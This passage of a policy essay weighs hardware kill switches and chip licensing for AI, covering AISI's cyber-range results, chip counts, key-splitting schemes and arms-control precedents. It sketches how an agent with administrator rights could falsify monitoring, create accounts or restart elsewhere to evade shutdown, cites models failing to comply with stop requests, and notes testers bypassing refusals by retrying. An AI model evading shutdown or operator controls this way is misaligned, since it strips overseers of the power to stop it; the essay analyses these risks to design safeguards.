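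AISI had spent five months building the network and had not planted a way in. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Progress has been fast. A model first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

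Real companies have defences that this network lacked. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded to the attack, and one Windows security feature was off. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected machines more easily than AISI intended. Because the models were pursuing a goal the testers had given them and nobody was trying to shut them down, the test shows what they can do but not how they would respond to a shutdown attempt.

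Still, operators usually monitor and stop an agent with software that is also on a network. They may watch a monitoring screen, revoke an account or send a command that ends the program. An agent with administrator rights over the machines running that software might falsify the monitoring, create another account or restart itself elsewhere. If models can gain such rights for a few hundred dollars, operators shouldn't rely on a stop that those rights would let an agent disable.

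This is a strong argument for putting the stop outside the agent's reach, though in a known data centre a circuit breaker that works only by hand would do that too. The licensing authority's computers would also be a target, so the authority would have to protect its private key much better than an ordinary company protects its network.

### How few chips a system needs

Running a model takes far less compute than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) the model trains on, while running it takes about two per weight for each token it produces. Training a model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about as much compute as generating 45 trillion with it. A single copy producing 100 tokens a second would take about 14,000 years to generate that many.

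AISI's test suggests roughly how few chips an attack might need. If an AI chip costs $2 an hour to rent, $168 pays for 84 chip-hours, or between five and six chips for 15.4 hours. This is approximate because OpenAI's prices may not match its costs, and the full model may need a larger group of chips, shared with other users. But Petrie designed the embedded off-switch to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. By the same estimate, 10,000 chips could carry out about 1,800 such attacks at once.

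Supporters of a hardware stop can reply that scale still matters. An escaped system would need many more than six chips to run thousands of copies of itself or train a more capable successor. If most chips required a licence, the authority might limit the system's compute while defenders used far more against it. That would help, but not against an attack that needs only one copy to succeed.

Improved efficiency makes the problem harder. Gomes cites estimates that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs were falling by about 30 percent a year, which accounts for only a twofold drop. Most of the rest probably came from smaller models and better software. Gomes also cites estimates that prices fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

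If the number of chips needed fell ninefold a year, a task that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 120 in two years. The number probably falls more slowly than the price, which also reflects cheaper hardware and competition between companies. Even so, regulators can't decide once how many chips are dangerous and expect that number to remain correct.

Training may also become harder to control. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to ten billion weights on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are small compared with the most capable ones, whose developers still use enormous data centres. For now, a chip licence would work better against a developer training the next leading model than against someone running last year's.

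### Open-weight models

New AI abilities reach open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers, within months. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by six to ten months. AISI later estimated the gap on cyber tasks at about four months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. That study covered progress only up to February 2026, and AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not match the larger jumps that followed.

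Even if open-weight models trail by ten months, one would match GPT-6.2 Astra's November results by September 2027. Hardware stops are unlikely to be widespread before 2032, so people could have such models for years before most chips could stop them.

Monitoring and limits on users depend on controlling access to the model, so they don't reliably carry over to open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by trying again. A hardware stop would therefore be especially valuable for open-weight models, but many of them can run on chips without one.

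Qwen 3.8 27B, for example, has about 27 billion weights, which take up about 13.5 gigabytes when stored at four bits each. That fits in the memory of a good gaming graphics card, so a licence requirement for data-centre chips would not affect someone who ran the model at home. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already make this easy. Of the models Biyani and colleagues tested, Qwen 3.8 27B most often failed to comply with their stop requests.

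A larger model would be easier to control because it needs more chips. At 4 bits per weight, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes, so just holding them in memory takes at least seven H100s. An authority could use a licence to stop those chips if they were new enough to have one. But seven chips fit in a single server, so an authority that watched only for large clusters would miss them.

### Counting the chips without a switch

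Suppose every new AI chip has a hardware stop from a certain date, and the world's total AI compute doubles every year. If owners keep all their old chips, the share of compute without a stop falls to 50 percent after one year, 25 percent after two and 12.5 percent after three.

Compute is growing faster than that. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson, of the research group Epoch AI) estimates that the total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Growth may have slowed more recently. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the amount sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total's growth rate will approach it.

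| Yearly growth in total compute | Share without a stop after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 2.5 times | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 3.3 times | 30% | 9% | 2.8% |

The number of chips without a stop is the same in every row. In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is enough for 1,500 clusters of the size that worried Petrie, and none of those chips has a stop that a regulator could use.

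Delay would add many more chips without a stop. If work started in January 2027, the first chips with a stop would arrive between the middle of 2028 and January 2031 on the CNAS estimate. With growth of 2.5 times a year, the world would have the equivalent of about 150 million H100s without a stop by the earlier date, and nearly 1.5 billion by the later one. Limited electricity would probably slow growth before it reached the higher figure, since the chips of January 2026 already needed more than 10 gigawatts. But the starting date still matters a lot, because at that rate a year's delay adds more chips without a stop than were sold in all the years before it.

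Old chips eventually wear out or cost too much to run compared with newer ones. If each lasted five years, the last chip without a stop would be gone five years after the rule took effect. However, the rule would give anyone who wanted to avoid a licence a good reason to keep old chips running.

Old chips may matter less for running agents than their share of compute suggests. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold. If newer chips explain the difference, the chips in use at the start of that year would provide 38 percent of the compute at its end but only 22 percent of the capacity to run agents. If better software explains it, the old chips would benefit too.

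Hardware stops would also spread fastest at the companies that courts can already reach. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the industry's. At that rate, about 6 percent of its compute would lack a stop two years after the rule took effect. Much of the world's AI compute belongs to other owners, who may replace their chips more slowly.

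A hardware stop also wouldn't cover chips from countries that don't require one. China's chips are still far behind in total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's in Tennessee. That is a serious disadvantage in training the most capable models, but a much smaller one in running a model that someone else has trained. Ansari warns that control over chips depends on a few companies making nearly all the advanced ones, and that this may stop being true before the hardware mechanisms are ready.

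### The systems a hardware stop could reach

A hardware stop would add the most protection against a system that can defeat its operator's software controls but still needs hundreds or thousands of recent chips. Such cases include a developer's newest model running out of control, a large group of agents running on chips in an unknown place, and an unauthorised attempt to train a successor. The stop would matter most where the chips are hidden and officials can't simply cut the power.

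An operator can stop a less capable system by revoking its passwords or ending its program, so that system doesn't require a hardware stop. A very efficient system can run on a gaming computer or a few old servers, which a hardware stop can't reach. As models improve, more of them may be able to defeat ordinary controls, but each ability also becomes available on cheaper hardware.

A hardware stop would therefore mostly delay any particular dangerous ability. If the ability first required 10,000 chips and that number fell ninefold a year, it would reach ten in about three years. At fortyfold a year, it would reach ten in less than two. Defenders could use that time to repair software or prepare for an engineered disease. The stop could remain useful for longer, because the newest and most capable models would probably still need many chips.

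How much time a hardware stop would gain depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. AISI could repeat its network test every six months with the best open-weight models and record the smallest number of chips on which any of them succeeds. The case for a stop in data-centre chips would be much weaker if that number fell from a few dozen to a single gaming card within a year, and stronger if it stayed in the hundreds.

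Biyani and colleagues measured whether models agree to stop, and AISI measured how well they can break into a network. Researchers should also test willingness and ability together. They could put an agent on a realistic network that includes the operator's shutdown controls, give it a long, harmless task, and then try to stop it. The test should include human defenders, and researchers should tell some agents to keep running no matter what and give others no instruction to resist. If the operators could still stop the agents told to resist, ordinary controls would deserve more confidence than AISI's results suggest.

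Governments also need a better count of the chips already in use. Current estimates rely on company accounts and analysts' guesses, and they don't show what happens to a chip when its first owner replaces it. If owners scrap old chips after five years, the chips not covered by a rule will disappear fairly quickly once it takes effect. If owners instead sell old chips to buyers in countries with little oversight, the chips will end up where a stop would have been most useful.

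## Who could hold the power without abusing it

In October 2026 Lisa Klaassen and Frazier raised three questions about AI kill switches: who can use the switch, what it shuts off, and when using it is justified. When engineers design a chip, they settle much of what the switch can shut off. The other two questions concern whoever controls the switch. A holder who could use it at will would have the same trouble winning developers' trust as James I had winning his lenders'.

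### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used two existing powers against a leading AI company, and its conduct gives some idea of how it might use a power to halt AI systems through their hardware.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until 5 p.m. on the 27th to drop those two. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also banned defence contractors from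 doing any business with the company, including non-military business.

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The memo relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after delivery, a claim the government no longer maintained. Lin also found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage by a company they had just threatened to declare essential to national security.

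The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) found ample support for excluding Claude. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement over its use in a military operation abroad had also left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it. The majority thought the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

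Both rulings stand for now. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

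The designation didn't halt any model. If the majority is right, the Pentagon simply changed suppliers, though that explains why it excluded Claude from its own systems much better than why the ban covered contractors' unrelated business. But officials who could shut down Anthropic's chips could have threatened to stop Claude for everyone. The judges' disagreement also shows how hard it is to establish an official's motive afterwards, so a safeguard that depends on proving bad faith would be weak.

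Going to court would also be slow. Anthropic went to the appeals court on 9 March and asked for an emergency suspension two days later, according to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court refused on 8 April, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". It had agreed to expedite the case, but its final ruling came 200 days after the case began. Judge Lin first ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). If officials had stopped renewing fourteen-day chip licences on 27 February, the company's last chip would have stopped working by 13 March. A judge might well move faster if a whole company were about to shut down, but the company would have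 to rely on that happening.

In June, the government used an export-control letter to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls the letter "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". Ten days earlier, the White House had chosen voluntary reviews of new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Hegseth treated the letter as vindication of his ban. These facts don't prove that the letter was a reprisal, since Amazon had reported a way around the model's safeguards. But they suggest that officials in a hurry will use whichever power has the fewest checks, and a chip licence without proper review could easily become that power.

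### China and the H20

Suspicion of a remote switch can do damage even where no switch exists. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let the company sell its H20 chip in China again. The agency cited American legislators' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Despite Nvidia's denial, Chinese officials spent the following weeks discouraging companies from buying the H20.

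The complaint may have been partly a pretext, since the agency published no evidence and Beijing has its own reasons for wanting Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But the complaint would be true if Washington controlled a switch that could halt the chips.

Ansari warns that many states would find a switch under one authority unacceptable. That is a political judgement, and nobody has polled governments on it, but countries friendly to the United States also have reason for concern. Maldonado argues in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) that the June withdrawal led foreign governments and businesses to see American AI as a "revocable dependency". She says this helps Chinese developers of open-weight models, which no American authority can recall.

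### Candidates for the key

The chip maker could act fastest, since it already keeps a record of its chips and could refuse a renewal within minutes. Makers of other machines have built similar controls. In 2022 Russian troops took John Deere harvesters from a dealer in occupied Melitopol to Chechnya, where a remote lock kept them from starting. But a chip maker answers to its shareholders, and Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The public would doubt that it would stop its best customers, and other developers would suspect it of favouring the companies it partly owns. Foreign buyers would assume it followed Washington's orders.

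A national regulator could act within hours or days. Its independence would depend on who can dismiss its head. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, whom the president can dismiss at any time. A July 2026 article on the national security website War on the Rocks proposes an AI security review agency established by statute, because the present process is vulnerable to "politics and personality".

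A statute may not be enough to keep a regulator independent. The law allows the president to remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. Developers who had quarrelled with the president would distrust an AI regulator whose members could be dismissed in the same way. Foreign governments would have no say in the regulator's decisions, even if it were independent at home.

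Judges are much harder to remove. American federal judges serve for life, though higher courts can overturn their rulings and Congress can impeach them in extreme cases. They can issue an emergency order within a day, but a full decision takes months. They rely on others for evidence and often defer to the executive on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did. Their job is to decide disputes, so they could not sensibly approve millions of routine renewals. A court is therefore better suited to reviewing a refusal than to holding the only key. People who fear a sudden catastrophe would consider a court too slow, and foreign governments would still see it as an American institution.

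An international body would answer to its member states, which would ease the fear that one country could switch off another's computers. But in the nuclear precedent, enforcement was slow. An Iranian opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. To stop an escaped AI system, the body's technical staff would need the authority to refuse a renewal immediately, under rules governments had already agreed on, and let the governments argue about it later. The countries that host most of the chips, above all the United States, would be reluctant to give foreign officials that much discretion.

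### Splitting the key

Splitting the power among several holders avoids having to trust any one of them completely, provided they are independent of each other. In the 1990s, the US government planned to split each decoding key for the Clipper chip, an encryption device, between two agencies so that neither could listen to calls alone. But both agencies, a standards institute in the Commerce Department and an office of the Treasury, answered to the same president.

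A key can be split mathematically. The private key in the earlier toy example was 7. Someone can hide it in the curve y = 7 + 2x + x² and give each of five holders one of the points (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) and (5, 42). Any three points determine the curve, and the key is its height at x = 0. The first three holders can work out 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Infinitely many curves of this kind pass through any two points, so two holders can't recover the key. Real systems use far larger numbers and let the holders produce a signature together without assembling the key in one place.

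If any three of the five holders can renew a licence, stopping the chip takes three refusals, because two would still leave three willing signers. If four must sign, two refusals stop it. In general, if t of n holders must sign, stopping the chip takes n − t + 1 refusals.

The choice of t determines which mistakes are more common. Suppose the holders judge independently, and each refuses to renew a harmless system 10 percent of the time and renews a dangerous one 30 percent of the time.

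| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chip | Chance of stopping a harmless system | Chance of failing to stop a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.05% | 47% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 41% | 0.2% |

Both the three-of-five and the four-of-five rule produce fewer wrongful stops and fewer failures than a single holder. The choice between them depends on how often dangerous systems come up. If one renewal in a thousand concerns a dangerous system, requiring four signatures instead of three wrongly stops about 73 more harmless systems per thousand decisions and prevents 0.13 failures. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if a failure costs more than about 550 times as much as a wrongful stop. If a wrongful stop costs a developer $137 million, one day's revenue for the company with $50 billion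 in annual revenue, a failure would have to cost more than about $75 billion. An engineered pandemic would easily cost more than that, but a mistaken order of surgical gloves would cost far less.

The percentages are per decision, and fourteen-day licences require 26 decisions a year. At these error rates, a harmless system would have about an 89 percent chance of being wrongly stopped at least once in a year under the four-of-five rule, and about 20 percent under the three-of-five rule. Holders would need to be much more accurate, or make renewal automatic unless something had gone wrong.

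The holders' independence matters even more than the threshold. If renewing a chip takes four of five signatures, a president who controls two holders can stop any chip alone. If it takes three, the president needs another holder to agree. A president who controls three holders can both stop and renew any chip under the three-of-five rule, but still needs an outside signature to renew one under the four-of-five rule. A high threshold therefore protects better against an official who wants to keep a dangerous system running, and a low threshold protects better against one who wants to shut down a critic.

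The treatment of Anthropic makes the second danger hard to dismiss. Requiring three of five holders to agree, with no government controlling more than two, looks like the better compromise. The US government then could not use the chips to stop an American company unless a foreign or independent holder agreed. Many American officials would reject that condition. The government could still go to court or send officers into the data centre.

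The chip can't distinguish a holder who refuses from one who is asleep, offline or under attack. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories among the open problems with splitting control, and notes that nobody has designed in detail a system in which several countries must agree to disable a chip. The internet's address system offers useful experience on a smaller scale. It depends on a master key that its keepers can use only when at least three of seven appointed volunteers attend a ceremony, usually four times a year. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed a ceremony by several days, but this didn't disrupt the internet because the existing signatures had weeks left to run. Chip licences would need a similar margin before they expire, even though it would delay a justified stop.

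### Mistaken stops and stolen keys

Many wrongful stops would probably involve no malice. On 6 December 2018, more than 30 million people in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day because a digital certificate in Ericsson's network software had expired. An operating licence could fail the same way if someone forgot to renew it.

A trusted company can also cause widespread disruption by mistake. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion. A developer restarting thousands of AI chips might have similar trouble, since the chips in Petrie's design lose their remaining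 allowance when turned off.

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations that depend on AI to prepare for a shutdown. Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work between suppliers after June, and to hesitate before using the most capable American models in critical operations. British legislators pointed out that hospitals were using Fable when it went offline. A second supplier is a good defence against an order aimed at one developer, but a poor one against a halt imposed through the chips. If both suppliers use chips from the same manufacturer, licensed by the same authority, a failure in the renewal system could take both offline.

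The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes much further. Its claim seems exaggerated while hospitals and power grids can still run without AI, but it will become less so if they stop keeping staff who know how to run them without it.

A stolen key causes the opposite problem, because the thief can keep running chips that the authority wants to stop. Something similar happened in 2011, when a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates proving websites were genuine. The hacker created more than 500 false certificates, and someone used one to spy on the email of about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. Browser makers then updated their browsers to reject DigiNotar's certificates.

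That remedy wouldn't work for Petrie's main design, because no update can replace a public key wired into the chip. The affected chips would remain vulnerable to the thief for the rest of their working lives. If each of twenty equal batches had its own key, the theft of one key would free 5 percent of the chips. Petrie also recommends storing keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can sign a message without revealing the key.

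Splitting the key makes theft harder, but requiring more shares also makes it easier to shut down lawful users. A thief needs three shares to license chips illegally under the three-of-five rule and four under the four-of-five rule. To shut down lawful users, an attacker has to stop holders from using their shares until the current licences run out, which means stopping three holders under the first rule but only two under the second. Accidental losses have the same effect, so if two holders permanently lost their shares, chips under the four-of-five rule could never get another licence.

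### What the chip can enforce and what the law must

A chip can enforce how many holders must sign and how long a licence lasts, but it can't check whether the holders have a good reason to refuse. Most limits on the reasons for a stop will therefore have to be set by law.

A few narrow triggers, such as the size of a computation, can be built into the hardware. But no circuit can test whether a danger is imminent. Nor can one apply Maldonado's proposed condition for restricting an American model, which is that the government must first show that the dangerous ability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign systems. The government might have struggled to show this in June, because Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws.

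Maldonado also wants written notice, a chance for the company to respond and fix the problem, fixed deadlines, an appeal, and milder remedies before a complete shutdown. Amodei had called for something similar shortly before the June letter arrived, including "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" (quoted by Rozenshtein).

Exceptions can weaken such rules. The 2018 law behind the D.C. Circuit's ruling already requires notice, an opportunity to respond and a finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But it lets an agency head delay the notice for urgent national security reasons, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic took effect on the day it notified the company. The appeals court was satisfied that Anthropic could contest the decision afterwards. Judge Lin, considering the parallel designation, saw no urgency that justified acting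 first. A law on chip licences will also need an emergency exception, but it could require the authority to resume renewals after, say, 72 hours unless a judge has confirmed the refusal to renew.

The hardware would not enforce that expiry. A chip without a licence stays off until somebody signs a new one, so holders who ignored the law could keep a wrongful stop in place. Designers could prevent this by also building a court's public key into the chip. The chip would then run if either three of the five holders or the court signed a licence, so a judge who found a stop unlawful could end it the same day without the holders' cooperation. However, the court's key could be stolen, and a mistaken judge could restart a dangerous system. Limiting each court licence to a few days would reduce both risks.

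Engineers could also build part of a public record into the chips. After the DigiNotar attack, browser makers began to require proof that a website's certificate appeared in a public log. A chip could similarly reject any licence without proof that it had been publicly logged, which would make it hard to renew a favoured company's licences in secret. Refusals are harder to record, because a holder who refuses produces no signature to log. The law would have to require holders to publish each refusal and the reasons for it, perhaps after a delay if the details would help attackers.

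Compensation depends entirely on the law. If a court found that the authority had wrongly stopped the $50 billion company for three days, the company would have lost about $411 million in revenue, and its customers might have lost more. Paying compensation from the authority's own budget could make it reluctant to act, so a levy on chips would be better. The AI chips in use in January 2026 were equivalent to roughly 15 million H100s, so raising $411 million would take about $27 per H100 equivalent, less than 0.1 percent of what an H100 cost in 2025.

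## Whether rival developers and states need it to trust each other

No court can order a foreign government to stop its AI systems. If the United States and China agreed to halt a dangerous kind of development, each would depend on the other to keep its word. Someone who thinks the law can control domestic companies might therefore still want a way to halt a rival state's AI systems through their chips.

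### The fear of halting alone

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each choose between halting and racing. The table shows A's score and then B's for each outcome, and higher scores are better.

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries like a mutual halt best, and each gets a payoff of 4 from it. A country that races gets 3 if its rival halts and 2 if its rival also races, while a country that halts alone gets 0 and its rival pulls ahead. If country A thinks country B will halt with probability q, A expects 4q from halting and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, from racing. A does better by halting only if q is more than two-thirds. B makes the same calculation, so two countries that both want to halt may race because neither is sure enough that the other will halt.

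The problem is worse if racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner expects lasting military superiority. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does. Even complete trust doesn't help, because a country that is certain its rival will halt can gain by cheating.

Suppose inspectors catch secret racing with probability d, early enough for the honest country to start racing again before it falls behind. A country that cheats gets 2 if caught and 5 if not, so cheating is worth 5 − 3d on average. An honest halt is worth 4, so cheating is worse than halting once d is above one third. If d is 80 percent, A should halt if it thinks the chance that B will also halt is more than about 22 percent.

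In this example verification changes the choice without anyone stopping the cheat. The deterrent is the prospect of losing the mutual halt.

A switch that stops every cheat the inspectors catch restores the mutual halt. The honest country then gets 4 instead of 2, but the cheat also gets 4. With inspectors still catching 80 percent, cheating is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2 on average, slightly more than the 4 from honesty. The switch protects the honest country better than inspections alone, but it also makes cheating less risky unless a caught cheat faces a further penalty, such as sanctions. Here the penalty would need to lower the cheat's payoff by only a little more than 0.25.

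### Licences, treaties and pacing

Organisations that suspect their competitors of breaking the rules tend to race ahead themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* presents chip licensing as a remedy, because the power to enforce a licence would build "confidence in mutual compliance". But a licensed chip can run a forbidden project as easily as a permitted one, so a licence alone proves little about what a rival is doing. Checking that requires attestation (a report signed by the chip) or inspectors.

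*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a full draft treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Smaller runs of more than 10^22 operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side could refuse. Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to declared sites.

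People enforce the approval rule, which otherwise works like an operating licence with two keyholders. The draft lists remote deactivation as just one method the treaty's technical body may use, alongside cameras, power measurements and inspectors. If no method gives enough assurance, the owner must turn the chips off while inspectors check that they stay off. So even a plan to halt the most advanced AI development, potentially for decades, doesn't depend on a switch in the chip. One reason is that Scher and colleagues think chip mechanisms able to withstand a state cheating in secret are probably two to five years away.

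Under the draft, a short-notice "challenge" inspection needs the consensus of a council on which both the United States and China sit, so either could block an inspection of itself, though each would still have its own spies and satellites. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold a year. If that continued for three years, a single H100 could do what 16 do today. The draft therefore also bans some research, but a few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to find than a data centre.

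It also assumes that the halt comes before anyone has trained a dangerous system. That assumption looks doubtful after AISI's network tests in December 2026. Scher and colleagues concede that if a dangerous system already existed, governments would also have to control the running of models, by more invasive means.

Less ambitious agreements may be easier to check. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances. Some would work with existing hardware, while others would need major investment.

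Rival developers have the same fear of stopping alone. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures at first (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The letter says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive both signed, which suggests that some leaders of competing companies would like a mutual slowdown. However, they risked little by signing, and the letter asks only for the option to slow down.

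Amodei went further in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want to halt training. First, each company would give evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to doing on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the leaders of some other large AI companies backed the call within two days.

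Companies might also agree to limit their models' capabilities, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They would need a measure of capability that is hard to game. Otherwise a company could appear to comply while its models exceeded the limit, and its rivals would have no more reason to trust it than before.

A hardware stop would probably add little trust between American companies. Evaluators inside each company could see whether it was keeping an agreement, and a court could punish a breach if Congress made the agreement binding, as Amodei's November legislation might. But neither safeguard would apply to a laboratory in Beijing.

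### What arms control achieved without a switch

The blog post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* credits verification technology with making extraordinary cooperation on nuclear weapons possible. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with inspectors, over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It works with the consent of its member states and, as Ansari notes, can't disable a plant remotely. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s, although alliances and the difficulty of building a bomb also help explain that.

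North Korea shows that inspection can expose a weapons program without stopping it. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection after finding signs of undeclared plutonium, and North Korea refused. A deal with the United States froze the country's reactor the following year, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

A remote switch wouldn't have helped, because North Korea built the reactor itself. Most countries can't make their own advanced AI chips, so a foreign manufacturer could put a switch in the ones they buy. This makes chips easier to control than reactors, but the advantage is weakest against China, which is developing its own chips.

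The Chemical Weapons Convention also relies on inspection and exposure. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but sarin killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. International investigators blamed the Syrian government that October, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote against it. This rule is much stronger than the consensus requirement in the draft AI treaty, but no member used it in the convention's first 25 years.

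Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, watched by each other's inspectors. The right to inspect lasted 13 years. In 2019 the United States left, accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned. No outside body could make Russia remove the missile, but leaving freed the United States to build its own. The two-player game assumes this response, which works only if the honest side still has time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would give the nearest Chinese company about six months to draw level. On that estimate, an American government that discovered Chinese cheating after a year would be too late to catch up.

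Nuclear weapons have hardware controls. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American weapons stationed with allies in Europe, so that nobody could arm one without a code from Washington. Nobody is known to have used a nuclear weapon without authority, though guards and procedures may deserve as much credit as the locks. The locks come closest to a stop that one country controls on another's territory, but the United States kept ownership of the weapons. The locks prevent a country's own officers and allies from acting without permission. They do nothing to assure a rival, and neither Washington nor Moscow has ever held a code for the other's missiles.

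When exposure fails, states sometimes stop each other by force. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges. *Superintelligence Strategy*, one of the plans Barnett and colleagues examined, would have states do the same with AI by threatening to sabotage any rival project that could upset the balance of power. But after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, so the attackers could see much less of what was left.

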